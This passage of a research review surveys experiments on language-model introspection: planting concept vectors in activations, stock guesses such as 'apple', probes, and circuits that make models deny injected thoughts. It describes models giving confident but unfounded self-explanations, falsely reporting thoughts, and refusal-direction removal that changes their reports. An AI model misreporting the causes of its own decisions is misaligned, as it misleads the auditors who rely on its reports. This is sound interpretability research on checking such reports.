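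Unassociated errors are the nearest factual counterpart to a default answer. They made up 84% of Llama's errors and 86% of Mistral's, though the cutoff probably inflates these figures, because many correct answers must also fall below the average for correct answers. The trend across subject popularity is more informative. For the least popular subjects, 94% of all of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, compared with 34% and 14% for the most popular subjects. So the more a model has learned about a subject, the larger the share of its errors that come from what it has learned.

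An unassociated error is not necessarily a popular answer, and Cheang and colleagues did not measure whether it was. Llama also had no single default answer in these cases, since it spread its probability over many answers. In associated errors, it concentrated its probability on a few answers, much as it did when it was right. That would help explain why confidence rose with co-occurrence in the film and song questions.

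The unassociated errors were also easier to replace with an admission of ignorance. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of them, Llama declined to answer 82% of new questions of that kind, though it also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) averaged the final activations over 500 trivia questions in each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one question and leaves a general preference for some tokens over others, which is close to a default. This preference was stronger for common tokens, and its correlation with log token frequency ranged from 0.50 to 0.57. When a model failed, the preference favored the wrong token over the right one in 67% to 82% of cases.

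Part of the tilt toward common tokens comes from the comparison itself. Ruscio and Thompson compare the right token with the one that scored highest overall, so each component of the score will tend to favor the winner. The tilt is real, but removing it rarely helps when the model has too little support for the right answer. Removing the part of the activations most closely tied to frequency restored the right first token in only 2% to 5% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2% for a random change of the same size. Raising the support for the right answer to the level of a typical success restored it in 83% to 92%.

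### Rare questions and common answers

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to label phrases from hospital discharge summaries with the standard codes used to record diagnoses. They counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the current US edition of the code book. Without a tool for looking codes up, the models hallucinated 11% to 19% of the codes they supplied.

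How often the models invented a code for a medical concept had almost nothing to do with how common the concept was. Born and colleagues estimated how common each concept was from 100,000 discharge summaries and found a correlation of −0.039, so the models did only very slightly worse on rare concepts. The correlation with the frequency of the phrase itself was −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the most error-prone phrases were abbreviations from routine blood counts, such as MCV and RDW.

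Born and colleagues tested whether models make more mistakes when the right answer is rare. A frequency prior concerns whether the wrong answers are common, so this result doesn't test it. Suppose a model gets 20% of birthplaces wrong, for villages and big cities alike, and every wrong answer is "Chicago". The error rate would have practically no correlation with the frequency of the true birthplace, even though every wrong answer was a common one. Frequency in hospital notes is also a poor guide to how often the matching code appeared in a model's training data, because doctors write the phrase and not the number.

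The study's findings on wrong answers give little support to the idea that the models fell back on a default answer. The models repeated a few invented codes often, but most appeared only a few times. When a code was real but wrong, it was about as likely to be more specific than the right one as more general, so the models did not generally fall back on broad categories. Born and colleagues do not report how common those real codes were. Invented codes are also an odd test of this, because no invented string of digits is more familiar than another.

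Popularity did not seem to change the type of error in an older study either. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, sorted 200 errors that Llama 2 made on facts it could state when they worded the question differently. A little over half were wrong names, whether the subject was obscure or famous, and the rest were vague or irrelevant replies.

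When a model answers wrongly, the right answer tends to rank lower if the fact is obscure. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines errors that models made with at least 95% confidence. In Mistral 7B, the first token of the true answer had a median rank of 6 among all possible next tokens for questions about well-known facts, and 42 for questions about obscure ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the median ranks were 5 and 16. Even rank 42 is high in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, though this may only mean that the model was predicting a name and the true answer began like many other names.

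### From facts about the world to facts about oneself

Researchers cannot repeat these comparisons directly on self-explanations. The wrong birthplace and the right one both have Wikipedia pages, so researchers can compare their popularity. But the true answer to "Why did you reject this application?" is a fact about one particular computation, which no text described before it happened. Researchers cannot check co-occurrence either, because no collection of documents links this decision to its cause.

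The two kinds of error that Cheang and colleagues separated suggest what to look for in a model's explanations. If a model has no information about its own decision, its explanation may follow from the form of the question, as the answer "Portland" did. The same few reasons would then come up whatever the application contained. A model might also cite something in the application that people often give as a reason, such as a large debt, even if it had no effect on the decision.

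An explanation of that second kind would be harder to catch because it would vary between applicants, it would refer to real details, and, if the factual results carry over, the model would be confident about it. An auditor who only looked for repeated stock answers would miss it. The auditor would have to change the debt and see whether the decision changes too.

Overshadowing may also matter when the details that distinguish one case from another are a small part of a long prompt, as they often are in an audit where a model answers the same question about hundreds of similar files. But in the experiments of Zhang, Li and colleagues, the text always included the decisive words. The cause of a model's own decision may not appear anywhere in the text, so we cannot use their formula to estimate how often a model would default to the common reason when explaining its decision.

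## Experiments that plant a concept inside the model

Researchers can check a model's report about itself, much as they can look up a birthplace it gets wrong, if they decide beforehand what the model should find. In concept injection, the experimenter chooses which word to plant in the model, so they know the right answer in every trial and can check whether the wrong answers are common words, concrete words or neither.

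### How the planting works

The pattern comes from the model's own activations. Lindsey gave Claude prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations of one layer just before the reply began. Subtracting the average for many other words removes what all such prompts have in common:

$$v_c=a_c-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}a_b$$

Here $a_c$ is the list of activations for concept $c$, $B$ is the set of comparison words, and $v_c$ is the concept's vector. To plant the concept, the experimenter adds this vector to the activations $h$ of a layer while the model works on an unrelated prompt:

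$$h'=h+\alpha v_c$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the concept is planted. The model does not detect the concept if $\alpha$ is too low, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent or the concept dominates it. With "vegetables" planted at high strength, Claude wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

In the unrelated prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. The model replies "Ok", and the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model writes its answer.

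Adding the vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, so naming the concept correctly may only show that the vector works. The word "yes" is better evidence, because it has no special connection to bread. Lindsey therefore counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, said yes before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words, at the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported a thought. Claude might have said yes only because the vector pushed it towards mentioning the word and a yes answer let it do so. Lindsey changed the prompt so that Claude could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18%.

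In most failures, Claude denied detecting a planted thought, although the concept sometimes appeared in its answer. When the concept was "ocean", for example, it denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Claude did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Lindsey also tried vectors that stand for no known word. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then Claude reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones. With both random and reversed vectors, Claude named things like "mirror", "water", "home", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness". Lindsey suspects that Claude made up these names, even if it had noticed something.

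### Noticing without naming

Lindsey's success rate can't test that suspicion, because it counts a trial only when the model both answers yes and names the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald scored the two separately. They used Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other common nouns, from "ability" to "youth", and planted each one at many layers and strengths in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. A smaller Claude model graded the replies. The rates below are shares of the coherent replies, averaged over strengths.

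| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a planted concept | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Said yes, best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Said yes, worst layer | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Named the concept, best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Named the concept, worst layer | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |
| Said yes with nothing planted | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

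The number of control trials is small. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%, and zero in 50 is compatible with a rate of about 6%. Both rates are still far below the detection rates at the best layers.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic". On this view, the models can detect that something unusual happened but can't identify it, and they name the concept correctly only because the vector pushes them toward the word. Qwen's results fit this view well, since its detection was best when the injection came at layer 30 and its naming was best at layer 70. Llama's results fit less well, because at layer 30 it gave an acceptable name in about four out of ten cases where it said yes. The vector may still have pushed Llama toward those names, but at that rate it was not simply giving a stock answer.

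### The wrong guesses

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers that named a specific concept, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. "Dog" was second for Qwen (6.0%) and third for Llama (5.0%).

Neither "apple" nor "dog" was among the 821 planted words, so models that guessed them were not picking up a word the experimenters had used. The lenient grader would probably have accepted "apple" for the nearest planted words, "fruit", "banana", "cherry" and "lemon", and so not counted those guesses as wrong.

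Lederman and Mahowald then compared the guesses with the planted words using published ratings, in which people scored thousands of English words for concreteness (from 1 to 5) and pleasantness (from 1 to 9). For Qwen, they repeated the comparison without "apple", because that one word, which is rated very concrete and fairly pleasant, could otherwise produce the whole result. The effect size $d$ is the difference in ratings divided by a measure of their spread. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

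| Wrong guesses compared with the planted words | Qwen, without "apple" (918 guesses) | Llama (267 guesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 4.06 against 3.70, $d$ = 0.30 | 0.28 higher, $d$ = 0.25 |
| Pleasantness | 6.59 against 5.79, $d$ = 0.56 | 0.63 higher, $d$ = 0.41 |
| Word frequency | not reported | higher, $d$ = 0.41 |

The guesses tend to be concrete, but the tendency is small when "apple" is excluded. The models leaned more toward pleasant words than concrete ones, which neither a preference for frequent words nor one for concrete words would predict by itself. Lederman and Mahowald describe both models' guesses as concrete, positive, calm and common, but the evidence for "common" is a result for Llama based on 267 guesses.

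The planted words are also an awkward baseline for judging how concrete the model's guesses are. Lederman and Mahowald chose them to cover a wide range of concreteness, so the list includes many words like "dignity" and "circumstances" that few people would name if asked what they were thinking about. A guess can be more concrete than this list without being more concrete than the model's other output.

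As explained earlier, the lenient grading weakens the argument that unrelated guesses show a lack of access to the content. But it helps describe the default answer, because it removes most guesses that the planted concept could have influenced. The remaining guesses are a fairly clean sample of what the models name when the concept doesn't guide them.

### Whether "apple" is the usual answer

A preference for frequent words does not explain the "apple" answers, as the earlier word counts showed. But a frequency prior could still favor the usual answer to a type of question. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald gave both models short prompts without planting a concept and measured the probability that the reply would begin with "apple".

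"Apple" is close to a standard answer when someone asks Qwen for a word. Its probability was 97% for "Name a word", as mentioned earlier, 35% for "Name a noun, any noun" and 21% for "Say a word". But it was only 2.1% when the request was for the first word that comes to mind, where the most likely answer was "Sun". Nobody knows which of these requests the question about injected thoughts most resembles.

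Lederman and Mahowald also measured the probability of "apple" while Qwen processed the injection prompt with nothing planted. It never rose above 0.014% at any layer. This is weaker evidence against a default than it seems, because a reply to that prompt normally begins with a word like "No" or "I", and the guess comes later. A more direct test would have a model with nothing planted complete the sentence "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used this opening to measure how well a model names a planted concept.

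Llama is the harder case because it rarely gave "apple" a probability above 2% when no concept was planted. Even after the prompt "Name a fruit", the probability was only 1.6%, although it was 88.5% after the bare prompt "A fruit:".

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the injection itself might create conditions that favor "apple," which would explain why Llama guesses it anyway. The control question about fruit, mentioned earlier, supports this for Qwen, which answered yes 22.7% of the time. The yes rate was no higher than 3% for any of the other 17 questions that Qwen normally answered with no. Llama claimed an interest in fruit in 0.7% of trials. Qwen's "apple" guesses therefore have two plausible sources, a stock answer to requests for a word and a push toward fruit, but neither explains Llama's guesses.

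The settings in which Qwen guesses "apple" also suggest that the disturbance plays some role. "Apple" made up more than 85% of its wrong guesses when Lederman and Mahowald injected the concept at layers 20 to 35 with strengths of 5 and 6, the two highest they tried on this model. A stronger vector carries more of the concept, so a model that relies on a prior only when it lacks evidence should guess "apple" less often. But a stronger vector also disrupts the network more, and the percentage covers only wrong guesses, so a frequency prior could still be involved.

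A footnote by Lindsey gives the best sign that the default exists without any disturbance. A version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic trained to avoid refusals, without the usual emphasis on honesty, sometimes reported an injected thought when there was none. It named "apple" and "elephant" most often. Lindsey saw no clear pattern, since the model also named an umbrella, a carousel, a vacation and the color blue, and the footnote gives no counts. Still, no injection had prompted these answers, and most of them were things that a person could see or touch.

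### What moves a model off its default

If the guesses come from a prior, better evidence about the planted concept should make the stock answer rarer. Lederman and Mahowald ran three further experiments that bear on this prediction, although they designed them to show that noticing a concept and naming it are separate processes.

In the priming experiment, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of a concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason, and then planted the same concept. Priming raised the rate of correct naming more than the rate of detection at every layer. For Qwen, the largest gain in naming was from 6.1% to 23.8%, and the largest gain in detection was from 22.7% to 34.1%. Llama's largest gains were smaller, from 8.1% to 17.4% for naming and from 28.7% to 36.5% for detection. When the word was in the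 text but no concept was planted, neither model reported a thought.

The models thus used the visible clue to decide what the thought was about, and much less to decide whether there was one. This is what we would expect if "apple" is a default guess that other information can replace. But it isn't evidence of introspection, because anyone reading the conversation could see the same clue. The default was also hard to displace, since Qwen named the visible answer in at most 26.7% of its coherent replies at any layer.

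The second experiment stopped the injection when the question ended, so the vector was no longer pushing Qwen toward the concept while it wrote its answer. Detection hardly changed, but mentions of the concept fell sharply when the injection was at layer 50 or later. This suggests that many of the correct names at those layers came directly from the vector. For this comparison, Lederman and Mahowald counted literal mentions of the word because they had found the grader too generous.

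At layers 20 to 40, however, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. These include the layers where it was best at noticing the injection. At these layers, whatever led to the right word was already in place before the reply began. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this lasting trace as evidence that models can sense the content of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a trace can persist and make a word more likely without the model recognizing it as a thought. This dispute matters less for the question of defaults, because on either view some information about the concept reaches the reply and competes with the stock answer.

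The third experiment measured how far into its replies Qwen named a concept. "Apple" and other wrong names came at around the 12th word on average. Correct names came later, at about the 15th word when the concept was injected at layer 20 and about the 43rd when it was injected at layer 35. A grader reading the replies word by word could often tell from the first word whether Qwen was claiming to detect something, but correct names were rare and came late.

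Lederman and Mahowald interpret this as the model immediately giving its default answer unless the vector is strong enough to change it. The timing fits this interpretation and suggests a practical check, since a name that comes immediately deserves less trust than one that follows some description. But they compared different replies, and a long opening description may give the vector more words in which to take effect. The delay could therefore be a cause of the right answer instead of a sign of it.

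### How much of the noticing is real

The argument so far assumes that the models detected something and failed only to identify it. If the disturbance itself made them say yes, then "apple" is still a default answer, but one added to a claim that had no basis.

Lederman and Mahowald's own controls raise this possibility. They planted concepts in a model and showed it a transcript in which a researcher asks a different model about injected thoughts. The model reading the transcript had no evidence about the other model, yet at many layers it reported an injection in the other model as often as it had in itself. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen also claimed in 29% of coherent replies to have hands that it could feel. At the same setting, it answered yes to the question about Donald Trump and the cow 16% of the time. But at the layers Lederman and Mahowald consider reliable, Qwen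 answered yes more often to questions about its own injected thoughts than to any of these control questions, so they hold that it does notice some of the injections.

In the revised version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald report that they have lost confidence in their original interpretation of how the models notice a planted concept. They had argued that at some layers the models had "direct access" to their own states, because the models said yes much more often about themselves than about another model. But the prompt about the other model was longer. When Lederman and Mahowald wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, the yes answers at the early layers dropped to about the same level as for the other model. A short prompt about another model produced far more yes answers than the long one, though often still significantly fewer than the question about Qwen itself.

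*Introspection or entropy?*, a critique covering 14 open models, proposes that injection simply makes a model less certain of its answers. A model is normally certain that no one has injected a thought, so when it becomes less certain, "yes" becomes more likely. The same should happen with questions like "Is the Earth flat?" On average across the 14 models, the shift toward "yes" was about equal for both kinds of question, though individual models differed widely in both directions. The proposal also predicts that injection will push models toward "no" when the obvious answer is "yes". It often did, but these results were also mixed.

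This explanation is less convincing for the two large models. Lederman and Mahowald measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on ordinary questions and found that injection mostly favored "no". In *Introspection or entropy?*, the shifts on the two kinds of question were only weakly related for some models, including the 235-billion-parameter Qwen.

In another test from the same critique, the experimenter planted one concept, such as "masquerades", and asked whether the model detected a thought about another, such as "oceans". If the models knew what the thought was about, they should have said yes more often when the question named the right concept. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference. These models therefore seem to have no usable information about the thought's content when they answer yes or no, so any concept they name afterwards has to come from somewhere else.

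Other attempts to repeat the basic finding have had mixed results. Macar and colleagues, a team that includes Lindsey, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms in Qwen3-235B and Google's open Gemma 3 27B, with several wordings of the prompt. They also found that detecting a planted concept and naming it depend on largely different layers. The version of Gemma without post-training answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not they had planted a concept.

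By contrast, the post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials with the same Llama model that Lederman and Mahowald used. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the post applies Lindsey's strict standard, which requires the model to name the injected concept correctly, and its injections were at layers 70 to 100. Lederman and Mahowald also found almost nothing at layers 70 and 80, and got their best Llama results at layer 30. As its author points out, the post covers only two concepts, "love" and text in capital letters, and a compressed version of the model.

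*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models from seven families and found that none could tell better than chance whether someone had altered its computation. The comparison included sham trials with no change, random changes with an equally large effect, and an observer that saw only the text.

Questions with a fixed list of answers give a better result. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that a small Llama model's yes answers about injected thoughts moved almost exactly in step with its yes answers to unrelated questions (a correlation of 0.999), so they were worthless as evidence. But when they planted a concept in one of ten sentences and asked which one, the same model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This worked only for injections in the first few layers.

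In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with ten words plus the option "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so they didn't need a grader. On concepts that they had selected because the models located them well, three small models picked the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average. With nothing planted, the models correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials. Random vectors of the same size brought accuracy below chance, so the models were responding to more than the size of the disturbance.

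A model can therefore have information about a change in its own activations and still fail to use it when the question is open-ended. One reason may be that the ten-way choice has no strong default answer, because Zou and colleagues screened their words so that the models didn't strongly favor any position beforehand. The question "What is the injected thought about?" allows thousands of answers, and the model is already much more likely to give some of them than others.

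### A model that can name the concept

The clearest evidence against a purely content-agnostic mechanism comes from models that can also process images. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed six such models a picture, planted a concept, and asked them to name the main object in the picture, say whether there was an injected thought, and give one word for that thought. All 150 concepts were concrete nouns, such as "dog" and "umbrella".

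When shown a plain gray picture, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 44.7% of trials. In 34.7% of trials, it also named the right concept without claiming to see it in the picture. It was right in more than three-quarters of the trials where it reported a thought, compared with about four in ten for Llama at its best layer in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment. Gemma reported a thought in only 3 of 972 trials with nothing injected, and never in response to random vectors.

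Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the vector alone could explain the correct names. They kept the injection the same but asked Gemma for the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the planted word in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when the question was about thoughts and only the exact word counted. This is the best available answer to the objection that the vector just pushes the model toward a word. It does not fully settle this, since the vector was active while Gemma wrote, and a space labeled "thought" might make the planted word more likely to appear than a request for any word would.

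The ability is also fragile. When the question about the injected thought came before the picture, Gemma reported no thoughts. When the picture contained an unrelated object, correct reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues could not compare questions about thoughts with requests for any word in one of the other models. The rest named concepts no more often when asked about thoughts than when asked for any word. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model came close to the pattern that Lederman and Mahowald describe. It reported a thought in 61% of trials but gave the exact word in only 3.3%, compared with 8.7% when asked for the first word that came to mind.

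In several cases in the same experiments, Gemma reported a thought when no concept had been planted. With one wording of the prompt, it did so for 93% of the pictures of objects. Its answers were abstract associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. They resemble the factual errors in which a model follows something in the question. A picture of an apple already accounts for the word "apple", so the typical *thought* about it is something else. Whether a model's default answer is concrete or abstract may therefore depend on what else is in the prompt.

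Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also found a direction in Gemma's activations that makes it more likely to report a thought. When they added this direction under their standard prompt without planting a concept, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 83% of trials, with answers such as "apple" and "happiness". Under the prompt that asked about the thought first, Gemma never reported a planted concept without the added direction, but named the right one in 38.7% of trials with it. The two prompts differ, and the false alarms probably come from only a dozen pictures. Even so, the results are close to what a frequency prior predicts for a single model, which is that it often names the planted concept when there is one and gives a stock answer when something makes it report a thought with no concept planted.

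## Measurements of what the network holds and does not report

A language model may give a stock answer about itself because the network holds no information about its own state, or because it holds the information but loses it before the first word of the reply. In the second case, a better question or some extra training could bring the information out. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to measure the network itself to tell them apart.

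### Two ways to read a network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. They collect activations from many trials with known answers, fit a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, and test the probe on new trials. If the probe beats chance, the activations contain information about the answer that simple arithmetic can extract. The network may still not use that information, because the probe learned what to look for from labeled examples, which the network may never have had.

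The logit lens needs no training. A language model turns the activations of its last layer into a probability for each token, and the logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of which token the model gives the highest probability partway through. The result can be misleading because earlier layers may not store information in the format the last layer uses.

### Disturbances that a probe finds and the model misses

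Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared the answers of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 with those of a probe on the same trials. The model read nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", while the researchers added a vector to the activations of one of them. The prompt then asked for the number of the altered sentence. The researchers took the most likely digit as the model's answer and trained a probe to predict the same digit from the activations at that point in the text.

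Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance for nine options. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The information was therefore available long before the model could report it, and the model learned to report it without post-training.

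These figures come from a favorable setting, which Rubin and colleagues chose after looking at many. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and they added it at the first layer. When they added it at layer 6, the finished model located it only 37.7% of the time.

The probe also scored 37.2% before training, when the network's weights were random. In a separate test on random networks, a probe did better than chance even 256 tokens after the end of the list (21.5%, compared with 10.9% when there was no disturbance). A random network has learned nothing, so the probe must be using a trace that the architecture carries forward without training. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model could succeed at this task without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

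Ferrara found that eight open models could not correctly report whether their computation had changed, and also trained probes to detect the change in two of them. At the altered layer, the probes were right 95.8% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 75% for Mistral 7B, where chance was 50%. At later layers, they made no errors on 48 test items. Yet on essentially every trial, Qwen answered that nothing had changed.

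The one sign of the alteration in Qwen's output was its stated confidence, which tended to be lower on altered trials. Given one altered and one unaltered trial, this difference identified the altered one about 65% of the time. Ferrara then fine-tuned the same model on 400 altered and 400 unaltered examples, and it answered correctly on all 200 new trials. These trials used the same kind of alteration in the same place as the training examples, so the skill may be narrow, but the result shows that the model could use the information after training.

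The evidence in Qwen's activations was strong, but the answer didn't change. A prior can apparently dominate whenever little of the evidence reaches the computation that chooses the words, even if there is a lot of it elsewhere in the network. "Weak evidence" in the claim about frequency priors should therefore mean that little evidence reaches that computation.

### How "No" became the default

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues looked for the point in the network where evidence stops being passed on to the model's report. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used transcoders, which are separately trained replacements for parts of the network. Transcoders split the network's activity into many "features", each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content.

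They first picked out the 200 features that pushed hardest toward "No" when the researcher asked about an injected thought, and called them gates. In ordinary text, many of these gates respond just before or inside negative answers to questions. The gate they studied most closely was most active when nothing had been injected.

Other features, called evidence carriers, suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each contributes very little. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the injected word is "granite", while others respond to things like interjections. An injection activates the carriers in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates in later layers, so the model no longer says "No" by default.

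Two interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate levels into runs with no injection, the model reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Changing the 200 features that pushed hardest toward "Yes" made no meaningful difference. These results suggest that the model answers "yes" mostly because the gates that favor "no" are suppressed.

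Resetting the gates had less effect on naming the concept, which depends largely on other layers. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a "yes" answer, Gemma named the right concept 46.2% of the time with the gates reset, compared with 57.7% before. So a model can deny having an injected thought when it could have named the concept.

The gates seem to come from post-training. Their characteristic pattern is much weaker in the version of Gemma without post-training, which answers yes about 40% of the time whatever the researchers do. OLMo 3.1 was tested at several stages of training. After pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, it often reported thoughts that nobody had planted. These false alarms fell to about zero only after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer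 more likely relative to the worse one.

Macar and colleagues then took the supervised version of OLMo and trained it further in several ways, using 5,000 pairs of answers:

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| DPO on the pairs | +14.4 points |
| DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 points |
| Imitating only the better answers | −13.5 points |
| DPO with better and worse reversed | −21.8 points |

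The comparison between better and worse answers seems to matter much more than the subject of the pairs, since pairs from any single domain had some effect and no domain was essential. A model can therefore acquire this default without specific training on denials of injected thoughts.

The default answer "no" comes more from training on preferences than from the frequency of "no" in pretraining text. The default is useful because it makes a "yes" informative, which it would not be if the model said "yes" 40% of the time whether or not a concept was planted. But it also makes the model miss many planted concepts. The same may not hold for every question about internal states, because OLMo learned to locate an altered sentence before any post-training. That question presupposes a change, so "no" is not a possible answer.

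The trained habit of refusing requests also adds to the denial. When a chat model refuses a request, its activations shift along a particular direction, which researchers can remove from the network. Removing it from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a moderate injection strength, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The gates remained, so the refusal habit appears to be an obstacle separate from them.

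Removing the refusal direction improved naming less than detection. The rate at which Gemma both reported a thought and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Subtracting these figures from the detection rates shows that Gemma reported a thought without naming it correctly in about 6% of trials before and 40% after. A model that has stopped denying its internal states may therefore give more stock answers about what they contain, because it now has to describe them where it used to say "No".

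Training can improve both detecting a concept and naming it correctly. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector on 400 concepts and added it to the network at all times. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 75 percentage points and detection with the right name by 55 points, with no false alarms. They think the vector mostly makes the model more likely to report information it already had.

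With Gemma and the large Qwen model, they also tried Lindsey's prompt, which lets a model discuss a concept of its choice if it detects nothing, and another that promised a reward for detection but a penalty for mentioning any concept. Detection remained moderate under both, with no false alarms, so the models do not need a concept to talk about to say yes. A prompt that described injected thoughts as being on the tip of the model's tongue led to more false alarms and fewer detections.

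Zou and colleagues found a similar division in three smaller models, using their task with ten positions and the option "none". A group of 32 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) influenced whether the model named a position or answered "none", and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. Resetting the first group made the models answer "none" even when the later heads still supplied the location. The components involved differ from those in Gemma, where no single attention head mattered much, but in both studies a default denial can hide information the network has.

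### A document that changes the answer

The denial also depends on the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues planted concepts in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model only while it processed the opening of a conversation. When they simply asked about an injected thought, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% with nothing planted and 0.3% with a concept planted. When they added a document that explained how transformers reuse stored activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%.

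The logit lens shows the lean toward "yes" appearing at around layer 48 of 64, peaking at about layers 58 to 62, and dropping sharply in the last two or three. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the drop, none of which they tested: post-training may discourage such claims, the pretraining text may contain few of them, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no".

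Other results make it less clear that the document taught the model where to look. When Qwen was asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, meaningless Latin filler raised its accuracy from 68% to 84%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document mostly shifted the model's default answer to yes. The model then answered yes in 97% of the cases where nothing had been planted, which largely explains why its accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%.

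To find out whether the network also held the concept itself, the researchers listed nine concepts in random order and asked the model for the number of the planted one. They used the logit lens to read its choice at layer 62. They measured the result as mutual information, which is how much the choice reduces uncertainty about what they had planted:

$$I=\sum_{i,j}P(i,j)\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

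Here $i$ is the planted concept and $j$ is the one the model chose. Random choices would give 0 bits and perfect choices 3.17 bits. The model reached 0.61 bits with no document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document.

The wrong choices look very much like the effect of a prior. When the planted concept was something else, "programming" still received about 36% of the probability on average and "truth" about 24%. The evidence had some effect, since "love" averaged 4.8% overall but rose to 38.9% when it was the planted concept. Bayes' rule predicts this mixture when the evidence is weak and the prior strongly favors some concepts. Heavy training on code could plausibly explain why the model favors "programming", but nobody has tested that explanation.

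These defaults were not concrete. "Cats" and "bread", the two physical things on the list, averaged about 0.2% each and hardly rose when the researchers planted them. If there is a tendency toward concrete answers to open questions, it did not carry over to this list.

Researchers dispute whether the result shows access to the concept. A push toward the word "love" could not have produced the result directly, because the answer was a digit and the injection had already stopped. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that a trace can last without the model recognizing it as a thought. Their data partly support the objection, since the concept was most recoverable (1.66 bits) under a prompt where detection was no better than chance.

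They report one piece of counterevidence. Across their 24 prompts, those that improved detection also tended to improve identification (correlation 0.68), but they found no significant correlation in two larger models. They did not test whether their model can tell an injection from a matching change to the prompt. The models that Singh and colleagues studied could not do this reliably.

### Activation readers and their stock answers

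If a model leaves information out of its answers, another model could read the activations and report it instead. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. It takes activations $h_k$ from the other model and adds them to its own activations $r_k$ at placeholder tokens in its prompt:

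$$\tilde r_k=r_k+s\,\lVert r_k\rVert\,\frac{h_k}{\lVert h_k\rVert}$$

The number $s$ sets the strength and is normally 1. This is similar to concept injection, except that the oracle has been trained on about a million examples of how to describe what it receives.

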